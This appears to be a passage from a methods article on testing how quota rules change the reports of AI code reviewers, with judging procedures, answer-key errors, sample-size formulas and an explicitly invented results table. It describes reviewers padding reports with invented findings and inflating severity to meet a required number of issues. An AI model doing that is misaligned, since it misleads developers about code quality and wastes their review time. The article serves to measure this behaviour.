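Results can also vary between identical runs. Song gave one model the same 30 documents, containing 150 planted errors, three times. The matching program counted 56 errors found in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third, though Song could not check the program's records against the model's raw output. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in all 20 reviews that Shen and colleagues repeated. A team should repeat some reviews to see how consistent its own reviewer is. Repeats make the result for an item more reliable, but they don't count as extra items.

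Failed calls should not count as empty reports, because they would make a rule look better at leaving correct code alone than it is. In Song's data, 14 failed calls counted as empty reports until an audit.

### What to count

The share of reviews that comply with the quota and the share of correct items that receive an empty report both measure obedience. A placeholder such as "no third issue found" counts as a refusal to pad, not as a finding. A reviewer that obeys a minimum never returns an empty report, so a low share of empty reports doesn't by itself show how much harm the rule does.

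The numbers of invented and inflated findings per correct item show what the reviewer used as padding. For the false alarm rate, the team could count an item as rejected only when the reviewer labels a finding medium severity or higher, as a gate might. Counting any finding as a rejection would put the rate at or near 100% under every minimum number of findings.

Recall on the inserted defects is easy to overstate. The matching program in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* accepts a finding if it names the right file, a compatible type of problem, and a line within five lines of the known defect. A language model judges the unclear cases. In a ten-line function, most lines are that close to the defect, and the program could credit a finding that names the right line but describes a different problem.

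Under a quota, each extra finding could match the defect by chance, so measured recall could rise even if the reviewer noticed nothing new. To check for this, the team can run the same program on findings about the correct copies, where the defect doesn't exist, and see how often it still reports a match.

To measure severity, the team groups findings that describe the same problem in the same item and compares their labels across rules. If "accepts temperatures below absolute zero" is labeled low without a quota and medium with one, the quota may have raised the label. The team can't tell from the reviewer's own label whether a finding is inflated. In Song's data, reviewers from other model families labeled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but they also gave those labels to 55% of the findings counted as false, some of which may have been real.

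### Judges who can't see the instruction

The judges should see one finding at a time, in random order, with no sign of which instruction produced it. A complete list could reveal the instruction, since most lists written under "exactly three" have three entries. For each finding, the judges first decide whether the problem exists and then whether its consequence matters under the agreed definitions.

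Kumar's judge labeled each comment confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A plausible comment was factually correct but matched nothing the human reviewers had said. That label would cover both a trivial remark and a serious bug that the human reviewers had missed, so a test of quotas also needs the question about consequences.

When a model judges reviews, specific questions work better than an overall score. Zeng and colleagues had people choose the better of two reviews, then had a model do the same. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other when it counted how many known problems each review covered, but much less when it scored each review from 1 to 10.

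If the judges see only findings about correct items, they may start dismissing everything, so the team should mix in findings that describe inserted defects. Shen and colleagues mixed their 27 rejections of correct changes with 27 rejections of wrong ones and hid which was which. The language-model judges decided that 24 of the 27 rejections of wrong changes reported a real defect within the issue. If they had dismissed most of those, their judgments of the other 27 would have been weak evidence.

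Judges also need the exact version the reviewer saw. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 comments from review tools without knowing whether the developers had acted on them. They rated only 24% fully accurate and 53% partly accurate. But 55 of the 80 partly accurate comments had identified a real problem that was fixed by a later change, which the experts could also see. Counting these with the fully accurate comments, 61% had identified real problems.

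A language model can do much of the judging if the same model judges all six rules and people check a sample of its judgments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge the same comments from nine review systems. For every system, GPT-5.4 rated the largest share of comments useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash the smallest, though the judges agreed on the direction of differences between systems. If GPT-5.4 judged one rule and DeepSeek another, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between the judges.

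### Answer keys and their mistakes

Published benchmarks use several kinds of answer key, and most were built to measure recall rather than false alarms. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes 100 code changes with 580 inserted, human-checked problems. Qodo also adds to the answer key any natural defects found in a final check. Song had no such step, so a correct report of an older defect counted as a false positive.

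Pereira and colleagues start with bugs that developers later fixed and trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. This gives them real defects, but only one known defect per change. They count other valid comments as useful suggestions instead of errors.

Zeng and colleagues use human reviewers' requests to identify clean code changes. A language model extracts the requests from each review discussion, and two people check the result. A code change is clean if nobody requested anything and no later fix points to a missed bug. Any comment the model reviewer makes on a clean change then counts as a false positive. This method is simple, but it treats a sensible suggestion the same as an invented bug.

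Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, combines findings from two to four models per item into an answer key that a person checks. The key omits any defect that every model missed. Only one of the 18 items had no defects, so the set can't measure false alarms. *Sphinx* (2026) includes 500 examples per programming language, 50 of them bug-free.

Even a careful answer key contains mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared a key of 136 problems in 50 code changes with the comments of 20 review tools. At least three separate tool families reported each of 41 problems that the key lacked. Many of the ones the researchers inspected were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. The key also contained false entries, such as a complaint about an empty method that the programmer had left empty on purpose.

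Some of the team's "correct" items will contain real defects. If 5 of 100 do and the reviewer finds all five, a measured false alarm rate of 10% is really 5 in 95, or about 5%. When a judge confirms a serious defect in a supposedly correct item, the team should reclassify that item under all six rules. A reviewer with a quota will probably find more of these defects because it reports more findings, and the team should count them in the quota's favor.

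The team should recheck the label on every item, not only on those the reviewer rejected. Otherwise corrections can only favor the reviewer. Shen and colleagues checked all 90 labels for this reason before changing 11.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose the reviewer rejects 10% of correct items without a rule, and the team wants to notice if a quota raises this to 25%. If each instruction gets its own items, the number needed per instruction is about

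*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false alarm rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With rates of 0.10 and 0.25, the formula gives 97, or about 100 correct items per instruction. With only 50, the team could reliably detect a rise to about 32% but not to 25%.

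Six separate sets would take about 600 correct items. Reviewing the same items under every instruction usually needs far fewer, because some code tends to cause false alarms under any instruction, and comparing each item with itself removes that variation. If *D* is the share of items on which two instructions give different results, the number needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*D* − (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

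If the reviewer rejects 17.5% of the items only with the quota and 2.5% only without it, *D* is 0.20 and the team needs 62 items. If the results under the two instructions were unrelated, *D* would be 0.30 and the formula would again give 97.

Such pairs are usually analyzed with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the two results differ. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong changes that it accepted at low effort, and missed one that it caught at low effort. If effort made no difference, a split at least this favorable to high effort would occur about once in 1,100 tries.

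Comparing five rules with no rule takes five tests, and each could produce a false positive by chance. A simple correction is to test each comparison at the 1% level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the number of pairs needed from 62 to 93. The exact form of McNemar's test needs somewhat more than these formulas suggest, so 100 pairs would be a sensible size.

Judging the findings takes longer than the review itself. If the reviewer followed the three rules that set a minimum, it would produce about 700 findings on the correct items alone. Judging those at five minutes each would take about 58 hours, so the team may prefer to judge a random sample.

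### What the results might look like

The numbers in this table are invented to show how a team could read the results from 100 correct items and 100 copies with one defect each.

| Count rule | Correct items with an empty report | Invented findings per correct item | Inflated findings per correct item | False alarm rate | Inserted defects found | Compliance on correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
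| No rule | 62% | 0.08 | 0.55 | 10% | 64% | Not applicable |
| At least one | 6% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 19% | 68% | 94% |
| At least three | 2% | 0.70 | 2.20 | 41% | 74% | 91% |
| Exactly three | 2% | 0.67 | 2.22 | 40% | 73% | 93% |
| At most three | 60% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 9% | 63% | 100% |
| Explicit empty report | 78% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 6% | 61% | Not applicable |

In the test, "at least three" finds ten more defects per hundred defective items than no rule, so a team that looked only at recall would choose it. But the test used equal numbers of correct and defective items, and the team's everyday work may be mostly correct. If only one item in ten has a defect, the quota finds one extra defect in 100 items. It also adds 2.27 false findings to each of the 90 correct items and perhaps 1.6 to each of the ten defective ones, about 220 altogether. At five minutes each, the team spends about 18 hours checking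 these false findings. The reviewer also rejects 28 more correct items.

By the break-even condition, the quota would be the worse choice for a weather page but could be the better one for an encryption library, where one missed flaw might lead to weeks of work. The quota also looks better if defects are common. If half the items had one, each extra defect found would come with about 39 false findings, which would take a little over three hours to check. A filter that removed 81% of the false findings and kept nearly all the real ones would cut the original 18 hours to about three and a half, not counting the cost of running the filter.

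The gain in recall is less certain than the rise in false alarms. If the reviewer found 16 defects only with the quota and 6 only without it, McNemar's test would give a 5.2% chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, if the quota had no effect on recall. Confirming a ten-point gain at that level of disagreement would take about 165 pairs, so a team that cares mainly about recall needs a larger test.

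With the explicit empty report, the reviewer found three fewer defects than with no rule, a difference that could easily be chance. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the two are equally good. The team should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, and afterward check whether the data rule out a larger one. Shen and colleagues used a margin of 15 percentage points when comparing effort settings, but a team reviewing a login system might not accept even five.
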